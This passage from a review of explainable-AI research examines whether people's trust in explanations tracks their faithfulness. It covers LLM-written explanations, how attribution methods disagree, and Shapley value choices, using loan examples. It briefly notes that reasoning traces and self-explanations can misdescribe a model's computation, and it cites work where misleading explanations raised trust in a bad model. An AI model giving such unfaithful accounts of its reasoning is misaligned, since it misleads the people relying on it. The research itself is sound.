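The title's claim that format does not matter is also stronger than the evidence. Trust rose by 3.5 points with rules, 2.6 with the chart and 1.6 with text, and the three groups' scores did not differ significantly. But with 71 people per format, an ordinary comparison of two groups has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about half a standard deviation. That is about 5 points on this questionnaire, nearly twice the overall rise in trust, so the experiment could easily have missed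 a difference between formats as large as the effect of having an explanation.

Explanations raised trust in the egg task but never in the tweet experiment, although both teams used the same questionnaire. Practice could be one reason. Another could be that the explanations in the egg task told people which settings to change, which they could not see for themselves, while four highlighted words in a tweet add very little for someone who has already read it. If the second reason is right, explanations raise trust by helping people with the task, whether or not they describe the system correctly.

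### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write an argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one, so the central worry is that people will rely on it too much. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a study of 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

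The researchers prepared Theta's explanations in advance by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. These texts are not quite self-explanations, because the researchers chose the answers, but Kim and colleagues say they resembled what ChatGPT wrote when asked only the question.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, each participant judged eight answers that the model DeepSeek R1 had given to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were correct. The participants had finished high school and knew enough to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw R1's reasoning trace, the chain of thought it wrote before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth group saw arguments for each answer, and a fifth saw arguments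 for and against it, all written afterwards by a different model, DeepSeek V3.

The table shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that people accepted in the two experiments. The last column is the difference between the two shares, in percentage points. A higher figure means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
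|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual questions** (Kim and colleagues) | | | |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| **Exam problems** (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*) | | | |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
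| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the first experiment, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw no explanation. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more likely. Explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often, and over-reliance rose from 78% to 83%.

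Kim and colleagues rightly warn about that rise, but explanations increased acceptance of right answers by more than acceptance of wrong ones. The average share of correct responses therefore rose from 44.5% to 47.7%, still below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Sources alone raised it to 52.6% and were the only addition that clearly reduced over-reliance.

The paper on exam problems concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Its figures only partly support this. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 58%, but traces left it unchanged and raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points.

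The paper also has its own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. On this measure the group without explanations did worst, at 47%, while the groups with explanations ranged from 41% to 44%. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and attributes it to the participants' limited knowledge. But all the groups had similarly limited knowledge, so the more natural reading is that the explanations helped a little.

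None of these differences is well established. The 25 people in each group judged four wrong answers each, so the rise from 54% to 58% comes from about four judgements, and the results section reports no significance tests. The benefit of the paper's preferred remedy, showing arguments for and against the answer, is also uncertain. The group that saw these arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but it judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, the same as the group that saw the trace.

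In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Explanations scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. When the answer was wrong, the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% without an explanation to 28% with one. A satisfying explanation can therefore stop people from asking a question that might have exposed the mistake.

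In the exam experiment, participants were asked whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided arguments did best, with participants finding them helpful in 83% of responses, even though a different model had written them after R1 answered, so they played no part in producing the answer. The reasoning trace, which R1 had generated on the way to its answer, did worst, at 56.5%. A trace can also misrepresent the model's computation, and the researchers did not test whether this one did.

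Many users take such text as a report of what the model did. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them about its responses. Nine thought the responses described, at least to some extent, how the system had reached its answers, especially when it listed its steps or cited sources. Three, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea. Sixteen people are too few to estimate how common the belief is, but the applicant who reads that the model refused her because of her short time in the job could easily share it.

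### Signs that made people more careful

Some features of a response helped people notice that an answer was wrong. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers happened to contain contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one.

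The researchers did not plan these contradictions, and all of them came from three questions, so something else about those questions might explain part of the difference. The responses also date from the summer of 2024. If newer models contradict themselves less often, their readers will get fewer of these warnings, even when the answer is wrong.

Sources worked differently because they gave people something to check, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% if they did not. The links may not account for the whole gap, because careful people may be more likely both to click and to be right. The links in the study were real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links could do harm by making an answer look more credible.

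The effect of an explanation also seems to depend on what people already know. In the exam experiment, participants who said they could not solve a problem judged 47% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 59% with the reasoning trace. Those who said they knew the answer judged 80% correctly without an explanation and 64% with the trace. These subgroups are small, but the pattern suggests that an explanation can help novices and distract people who could have relied on their own knowledge.

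### Trust compared with faithfulness

To find out whether people trust the explanations that deserve it, researchers have to compare measurements of trust or reliance with measurements of faithfulness, and few of these studies did. Haag wanted to examine whether the validity of explanations affected the pooled results, but most experiments did not report validity or varied it too little.

Papenmeier and colleagues are a clear exception, since they measured how faithful their highlights were and recorded both trust and behaviour. Sharma and colleagues may be a second exception, for language models. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, they found in 2024 that people who saw one response at a time considered unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as genuine ones. The table groups the studies by kind of explanation and marks gaps in them with a dash.

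| Kind of explanation | Stated trust | Reliance | Compared with faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | Papenmeier and colleagues; Ventura and colleagues | Papenmeier and colleagues | Papenmeier and colleagues |
| Counterfactuals | – | – (Haag pooled task performance only) | – |
| Text written by language models | *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* | Kim and colleagues; *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* | Possibly Sharma and colleagues, for trust |
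| Circuits | – | – | – |
| Advice on machine settings | Chakraborty and colleagues | – (task success only) | – |

Two earlier experiments come close to filling the last column. *How do I fool you?* showed that misleading explanations could raise experts' trust in a bad model. Baer and colleagues controlled exactly how correct their explanations were, but they measured how well people could predict the AI, not how much they trusted it.

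The gap should be easy to close for counterfactuals, since they take little work to check. It is harder to close for circuits, because few loan officers could read one. An experiment would probably have to test a plain-language description of the circuit, and people's trust might then depend more on the description than on the circuit itself.

Even for attributions, the comparison by Papenmeier and colleagues leaves out unfaithful explanations that look plausible, the case that matters most in practice. Their unfaithful highlights were random, so people could often reject them on sight. A better experiment would vary faithfulness and plausibility separately. Loan officers might see a refusal attributed either to debts or to the applicant's postcode, from a model that really relied on one or the other. The researchers would ask the officers how likely it is that the named feature drove the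 refusal, and count how often they followed the model when it was wrong. If officers believed the attribution to debts just as readily when the model had used the postcode, their trust would depend only on plausibility.

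## Measuring how far explanations of one decision disagree

A loan officer who sees only one attribution for a refused loan can't tell whether another method would have ranked the reasons differently. To find out how often methods disagree, researchers run several on the same decision and score how similar the results are. In the best-known study of this kind, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreement in their work, and used the interviews to define six measures of it.

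### The six measures

Suppose a lender's model scores each application, and two methods explain why one applicant's score was too low. Each method assigns a number to each feature, and a negative number means the feature counted against her.

| Feature | Attribution A | Attribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Debt | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Income | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Savings | +0.10 | +0.20 |
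| Account age | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Four of the measures use only the top *k* features, those with the largest numbers regardless of sign. With *k* = 3, the top features in A are missed payments, debt and income, and those in B are debt, missed payments and savings. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement use all five features here. On every measure, a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Measure | Definition | Score |
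|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* features that the two lists have in common | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are in both lists and in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists and have the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |
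| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that are in the same order in both | 0.8 |

Missed payments and debt appear in both lists with a minus sign, so feature agreement and sign agreement are each 2/3. But these two features are in opposite order, and the third feature is different in each list, so no position matches.

The rank correlation is based on the difference between each feature's two positions, squared and added up across all the features. Four features moved by one place and account age didn't move, so the total is 4. For *n* features, the correlation is 1 − 6 × total / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), which here is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For pairwise rank agreement, five features make 10 pairs, and eight of them are in the same order in A and B. The other two pairs, missed payments and debt, and income and savings, are reversed.

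A vendor could therefore report an agreement of 0.8 while a critic reports 0, and both would have calculated correctly. Rank agreement is especially strict because a feature that moves by one place counts the same as one that drops out of the list. Krishna and colleagues also tried a less strict version that subtracts a little for each place a shared feature has moved. It gives 0.44 here.

The choice of *k* matters as well:

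| Measure | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The two methods give different features if the lender tells applicants only the main reason, but the same two features if it tells them the two main reasons.

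The applicant might care most about the disagreement over her income, which helped her according to A and hurt her according to B. With *k* = 3, sign agreement doesn't detect this reversal, because income is not among B's top three features. The rank correlation doesn't detect it either if researchers order the features by size alone. If they order them from most helpful to most harmful, the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so a paper that reports a rank correlation should state which order it used.

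Scores also need to be compared with chance. Two random rankings of *n* features would share, on average, *k*/*n* of their top *k*. In the loan case that is 0.6, so a feature agreement of 0.67 is barely above chance. Random rankings would average 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement and 0 on rank correlation. The correlation of 0.8 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two random rankings of five features would score at least that high one time in 15.

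### Results for tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to six models, using four datasets. Two of the methods were LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates each feature's contribution from a sample of feature combinations. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, Gradient times Input (which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value), SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over points near the input) and Integrated Gradients. The team treated disagreement as more than trivial when the rank correlation was below 0.5 or any of the other five scores was below 0.75.

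One dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The team trained a neural network to predict the tool's risk score, high or low, from seven features. Six explanation methods make 15 pairs, and 14 of these pairs had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. The same pair could have positive correlations for many other defendants, so this result doesn't show that the methods usually contradicted each other.

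Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were slightly higher than the other scores on COMPAS, but this is weak evidence that the methods agreed, because the researchers compared the top five features out of only seven. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists would share 71% of their features on average, which is close to the 75% threshold.

Random sampling is an unlikely cause of these conflicts. Seven features can be present or absent in only 2⁷ = 128 combinations. In a 2022 version of the paper, the team used all 128 to calculate the SHAP values exactly. For the published version, they used 2,000 samples, about 16 times the number of possible combinations. The plain gradient and Gradient times Input involve no sampling, and they were one of the pairs that disagreed most consistently.

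On German Credit, a standard set of loan records with 20 features, the methods sometimes disagreed more than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest this may be because more features allow more possible rankings. Their follow-up gives this idea little support, because overall disagreement did not change drastically when they added datasets with 54 and 128 features. However, LIME and KernelSHAP matched the other methods much less well on the largest dataset. The type of model also seemed to matter, since disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model.

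Disagreement was greater for text. The team used a network that sorts news articles by topic and compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, but many of those words could be on both lists in different positions. For example, the plain gradient and Gradient times Input had a feature agreement of 0.61, compared with about 0.25 expected by chance. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27 and KernelSHAP's was 0.11, both well below the team's threshold of 0.5.

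The image results include both very high and very low agreement. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units may explain the difference. This is plausible because a picture has far fewer regions than pixels to rank, but the two results also come from different methods. Researchers could separate the two influences by adding up the pixel scores within each region and comparing Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad again.

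### Earlier and later measurements

Three years before the published version of that study, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) found low agreement on text. It compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two forms of SHAP on 500 examples from each of five datasets. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that two explanations rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. In the loan case, tau would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

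The average was 0.27, not counting comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant. If there are no ties, this means two methods put about 63% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The average was 0.43 for a BiLSTM, an older kind of network. It was 0.11, or about 55% of pairs, for DistilBERT, a small model built on the Transformer design that today's language models use.

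On short film reviews, agreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT fell from 0.87 on the BiLSTM to 0.05 on DistilBERT, even though the two networks were almost equally accurate (83% and 84%). Higher accuracy therefore did not account for the whole difference in agreement. Checking that these methods agreed on the older network would not have shown that they agreed on the newer one.

Later studies use newer models but fewer measures. *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) compares five attribution methods on three large models of DNA sequences. Rank correlations between the methods were low, and the 20 sequence positions that each method ranked highest overlapped little. No single model or biological target accounted for this. The result supports the idea that disagreement persists in newer models, but it may not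 carry over to decisions such as loan applications, which involve very different data.

For language models, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports a less direct test. The researchers used LIME and a form of Integrated Gradients to rank the same written explanations for 10,880 question-answering examples. The two rankings agreed moderately overall, but they put the same explanation first only about 20% of the time. How poor that agreement is depends on how many explanations were ranked for each example, since with five, chance alone would give 20%.

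In credit models, and not only in invented examples, how much two explanations appear to agree can depend heavily on the measure. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top 10 features, but Kendall's tau for the order of those eight was only 0.43. With only eight features, a tau of that size could easily be due to chance, so the result neither establishes nor rules out a real similarity in the order.

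The tau also leaves out the most obvious conflict, which is over whether the applicant owned a home. LIME ranked this feature first and SHAP ranked it 11th, so it was not among the eight shared features used to calculate the score. These rankings describe the models' behaviour across many applications, though, and the methods could agree more or less about any one applicant.

*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports a lower overlap for the German Credit dataset. With models based on decision trees, LIME shared six of its top 10 features with the SHAP methods. If the models used the dataset's usual 20 features, two random lists of 10 would share five on average.

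### When methods agree because they are related

Some methods agree much more than others. On COMPAS and German Credit, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* found that its three SHAP methods all gave the same top 10 features on German Credit, and attributed this to their shared method of calculation.

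The pattern also appears inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares ways of scoring sparse features, the simpler components of a network's activity. The scores from two gradient methods correlated strongly with each other and moderately with those from SHAP. The weights of a probe that takes the same components as input were largely unrelated to all three sets of scores.

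Another family of methods explains an output by identifying the training examples that influenced it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that these methods also fell into groups. Methods that use gradients agreed with one another but had almost no correlation with methods that compare embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text.

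A lender that gets the same reasons from three versions of SHAP has little more evidence that those reasons are correct than it would have from one version. Agreement between LIME and a gradient method would be stronger evidence because they calculate their scores differently, though both could still be wrong.

### Counterfactuals and self-explanations

The six measures were designed for attributions and do not fit counterfactual explanations well, because a counterfactual doesn't rank features or give them weights. Researchers can still compare which features each counterfactual changes. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), ten programs that search for counterfactuals produced widely varying explanations for one loan application from a set of Australian credit records.

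This disagreement doesn't show that any of the 10 programs made a mistake, since one refusal has many true counterfactuals. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that programs differ most when they pursue different goals, such as changing as few features as possible or keeping the altered application realistic. The same program can also return several valid answers. A low score for counterfactuals therefore mostly reflects how many ways there were to change the decision.

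A language model's explanations of its own decision can disagree with each other. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tests models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. The researchers asked each model for a feature attribution and a counterfactual for the same decision, then checked whether the counterfactual changed the features that the attribution ranked highest. The overlap was low for ChatGPT-5 and especially for Llama-3.1, and higher for Claude-4.6.

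A low overlap should make a reader suspicious, but it doesn't prove that either self-explanation is false. It may be hard to change an important feature enough to reverse a decision, while a small change to a less important one may reverse it if the case is close. Nor does a high overlap show that the explanations are accurate, since a model could write two matching accounts that both misdescribe its computation.

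### What a low score can establish

Researchers need to know how much each method's results vary between runs before they attribute a disagreement to the difference between two methods. LIME and sampled versions of SHAP make random draws, so running either of them twice can give slightly different numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this variation by repeating each method on the same inputs with different seeds, the numbers that start the random draws. It counted a change in an attribution as large only if it exceeded 95% of the changes that repetition alone produced. The paper studied the effect of splitting a numerical feature into bands, but the same check would work for comparing methods.

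Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two methods is informative only if they share assumptions such as the reference input and the way they alter features. In their view, many published comparisons don't meet this condition, including those between the plain gradient and KernelSHAP. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into features of the same size.

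This objection limits what we can conclude from the scores about the quality of the methods. But the disagreement can still harm an applicant, who receives a list of reasons without the assumptions behind it. If one list puts debt first and another puts it fifth, she could reasonably draw different conclusions from them, even if both calculations are correct.

Neely and colleagues object to using agreement as a test of faithfulness. Some earlier researchers had assumed that a faithful method should rank features much as established methods do, but nobody had shown that the established methods were right, and several different rankings may describe a complicated model equally well. Without a known correct ranking, a correlation measures only how similar two rankings are. Low agreement is still a good reason to investigate, particularly when two methods that should calculate the same thing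 give a feature opposite signs.

### How data scientists chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study of what people do when explanations conflict. The 25 participants, 12 of whom had been in the earlier interviews, were graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and data scientists or engineers from industry. Each compared five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's decisions.

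In 68% of responses, participants thought that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked cases with high disagreement, so this figure doesn't show how often people encounter such disagreement at work. The answers do suggest that people can see some of the measured differences. Consistent with the scores, everyone who compared the plain gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, while everyone who compared it with Integrated Gradients saw some disagreement.

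When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose either explanation or answer "it depends", and they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the options, and Gradient times Input only 7.0% of the time. The study did not establish that KernelSHAP's explanations were more faithful.

Participants' reasons had little to do with testing the model. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recently its paper had come out. In another third, participants said one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. In a further 23%, they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes such conflicts easier to see by displaying LIME, two forms of SHAP and the model's decision rules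 side by side. Three specialists found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions. But users judge the agreement by eye and settle conflicts with their own knowledge of the subject, so they could still prefer a plausible explanation to a faithful one.

The online study also asked whether people encountered disagreement between explanations in their everyday work, and 14 of the 19 who answered had. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear way to resolve the disagreement, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The 2022 version of the paper combines the first two groups into a figure of 86%, but this is 12 of 14 people, too few to generalise to the profession.

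## Why attribution methods disagree about the same model

Two attribution methods can give different reasons for one decision even when both calculations are correct, because most methods measure different things. One may measure how fast an applicant's risk score would rise if her debts grew slightly. Another may measure how many points her debts added compared with some other applicant. Both results are labeled "debts", so someone who sees only the numbers can't tell what each one measures.

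The table gives simplified versions of the formulas, which Sarpong and Commey write in a common notation. Here *f* is the model, *x* is the actual input, *xᵢ* is its value for feature *i*, and *r* is the reference input.

| Method | Number for feature *i* | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* | How fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly |
| Gradient times Input | *xᵢ* × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* | The feature's contribution if that slope held all the way from zero |
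| Integrated Gradients | (*xᵢ* − *rᵢ*) × the average of ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* along the straight line from *r* to *x* | The feature's contribution to the difference between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*r*) |
| LIME | The weight of feature *i* in the simple formula *g* that minimises Σ π(*z*)[*f*(*x*(*z*)) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*) | The feature's weight in the best simple imitation of the model near *x* |
| Shapley value | Σ [*s*!(*d* − *s* − 1)!/*d*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)] | The average change in the output when the feature joins the others |

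The average in the third row is an integral, ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*(*r* + *t*(*x* − *r*)) d*t*. Programs approximate it by adding up gradients at a few dozen to a few hundred points.

In LIME's formula, *z* is a list of ones and zeros that defines an altered copy of the applicant, *x*(*z*). A one keeps the applicant's value for a feature and a zero replaces it. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and Ω(*g*) penalises complicated formulas *g*.

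SHAP methods calculate or estimate the Shapley value, which is the average change in the model's output when feature *i* is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. If *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in set *S* are known, adding feature *i* changes the output by *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*). The Shapley value sums these changes over every set *S* of other features, weighting each change by the share of orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. That share is *s*!(*d* − *s* − 1)!/*d*!, where *s* is the number of features in *S* and *d* is the total number of features.

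### A model with nothing hidden

Attribution methods can disagree even when anyone can read the model. Suppose a lender calculates risk scores as *f* = 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* is an applicant's debts in thousands of euros and *b* is the number of payments she has missed. One applicant owes €4,000 and has missed one payment, so her input is (4, 1) and her score is 8 + 3 = 11.

| Method | Debts (*a*) | Missed payments (*b*) |
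|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient times Input | 8 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients from (5, 0) | −2 | 3 |

The gradient consists of the formula's two weights, so it ranks missed payments first. Gradient times Input multiplies each weight by the applicant's own value, which puts debts first. Integrated Gradients here compares her with someone who owes €5,000, has missed no payments and scores 10. She owes €1,000 less, which lowers her score by 2, and her missed payment raises it by 3. Her debts are therefore the largest reason for a high score under Gradient times Input but count in her favour under Integrated Gradients.

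All three calculations are correct. The last two rows also pass the completeness check, since 8 + 3 is the difference between her score and the score of someone with no debts or missed payments, and −2 + 3 is the difference between 11 and 10. If the lender reran Integrated Gradients from (0, 0), it would get 8 and 3, the same as Gradient times Input. The results therefore disagree only because the methods differ in whether they report a slope or a contribution, and in whom they compare the applicant with.

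Even the units can change an attribution. If the lender recorded debts in euros instead of thousands of euros, the gradient for debts would fall from 2 to 0.002, while the other two methods would give the same scores. Gradient times Input, however, depends on where a scale puts its zero. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that an attribution should be the same whether a model reads temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose an output rises by 1 for each degree Celsius. At 20 °C, Gradient times Input gives temperature a score of 20. The same temperature is 68 °F, and the slope per degree Fahrenheit is 1/1.8, so the score becomes about 38.

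An explicit reference input avoids that problem, but someone still has to choose one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a reference input of all zeros can produce misleading numbers because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. In one of its examples, the reference input is an average person, so height and weight get no credit for someone of average height and weight, however heavily the model relies on them. In images, zero usually means black, and Sarpong and Commey point out that black pixels can be evidence. They also report that Sturmfels and colleagues found that, for the same model and input, Integrated Gradients could give most features a different sign when the reference input was an average instead of zero.

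### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most methods measure a feature's contribution by removing it, but few models accept an application with a blank in it, so the method has to fill in a value. A method that uses a single reference input, as in the example above, takes the value from that input. SHAP methods more often average over many possible values, which they can do in two ways.

Suppose the method removes the applicant's time in her job. A marginal value function replaces it with values from all applicants, whatever their age or income. A conditional value function uses only values from applicants who resemble her in the remaining features. If *S* is the set of remaining features, the marginal function is the average of *f*(*x_S*, *X*_rest) over all applicants' values for the missing features, and the conditional function is the average of *f*(*X*) over applicants whose features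 in *S* match hers. Some papers call these functions "interventional" and "observational", respectively. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. The model is *f* = *a*, so it ignores *b* completely. In the data, however, *b* always equals *a*, and both are 0 for half of the people and 1 for the other half. For a person with *a* = *b* = 1, the value functions are:

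| Features known | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only *a* | 1 | 1 |
| Only *b* | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The difference comes from the third row. When only *b* is known, *a* must be 1, so the conditional average rises to 1. The marginal version still fills in *a* with a 0 or a 1, whatever *b* is.

The Shapley value of *b* is the average of what it contributes when it is added first and when it is added second. In the marginal version, both contributions are 0, so *b* gets 0 and *a* gets the full 0.5 by which this person's output exceeds the average. In the conditional version, *b* contributes 0.5 if added first and 0 if added second, so it gets 0.25, half of the credit, even though the model never uses it.

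Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional version is wrong for explaining a model. A model's inputs cause its output, so the way to measure an input's influence is to change it and leave the others alone, which leads to the marginal average. This argument holds whether or not debts cause missed payments in the outside world. The original SHAP paper had defined its values conditionally and used marginal averages only as an approximation, because conditional ones are hard to calculate. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation the right method, and they think researchers who later tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately made it worse.

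The same effect appears in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, using records of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features, but conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven as well. The conditional values also depended heavily on tiny details of the data. The simplest way to calculate them is to average over patients in the records with exactly the same values. If a little random noise makes every value unique, any one feature is enough to identify the patient, so the first feature added gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same value.

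Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor who sees credit assigned to a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, see a possible use for the same behaviour. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional version gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs. A lender that has deleted applicants' sex from its model could similarly discover that the remaining features stand in for it.

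Both points hold because they concern different questions. An auditor may want to know whether the model uses the applicant's sex directly, or whether its scores carry information about her sex indirectly. A feature can receive conditional credit in either case, so that credit alone doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and offer one experiment in support of each side. In the first, they trained a model on records from the lending website LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

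This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the marginal ranking was almost certain to win. The model was a logistic regression, whose log odds are linear, and the team measured success in log odds. For a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, or β*ᵢ*(*xᵢ* − μ*ᵢ*). That is exactly how much the score changes when someone resets the feature to the average. The experiment illustrates what the marginal version measures, but it can't show that applicants would find that measure more useful.

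The second experiment used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. The team simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a model on the result and checked which ranking found more of the 40. The conditional version did better. The type of model they used tends to pick one gene from a group that rises and falls together and ignore the rest, so it could easily leave out a true cause. Conditional values spread the credit across the group. But Chen and colleagues also found that a different type of linear model, which spreads its weights across such groups, could provide much of the same benefit without conditional values. Biologists want to learn about the genes rather than about any particular model, but a refused applicant wants to know about the model that refused her, so the marginal version is the better default for her.

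### Applicants who could not exist

If the marginal version fills in age and time in the job independently, however, the model will have to score cases such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in her job. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that some of these combinations may be physically impossible. LIME and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, create similar inputs. The training data contained no such cases, so the attribution depends on the model's unchecked guesses about them.

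In the example with two identical features, *b* always equals *a*, so the models *f* = *a*, *f* = *b* and *f* = 2*a* − *b* give the same output for every real person. But for someone with *a* = *b* = 1, the marginal Shapley values of *a* and *b* differ between the models. They are (0.5, 0) for the first, (0, 0.5) for the second and (1, −0.5) for the third. The conditional Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25) for all three.

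For this reason, according to Sarpong and Commey, Aas and colleagues prefer conditional values in risk management. But conditional values require an estimate of which applicant characteristics occur together, usually from a second statistical model, and errors in that model will pass into the explanation. A lender who wants to avoid attributions based partly on impossible applicants therefore has to accept ones that depend partly on a second model.

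### Interactions between features

Attribution methods also disagree because some features matter only in combination, and the methods divide the credit for a combination differently. They would disagree in this way even if every feature were independent.

A hypothetical lender adds 10 points to an applicant's risk score if she has both high debts and a short time in her job, and 6 points if she has missed a payment. Neither high debts nor a short time in the job adds anything alone. An applicant with all three problems scores 16, compared with 0 for someone with none.

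| Way of measuring | High debts | Short time in job | Missed payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the feature to an applicant with no problems | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
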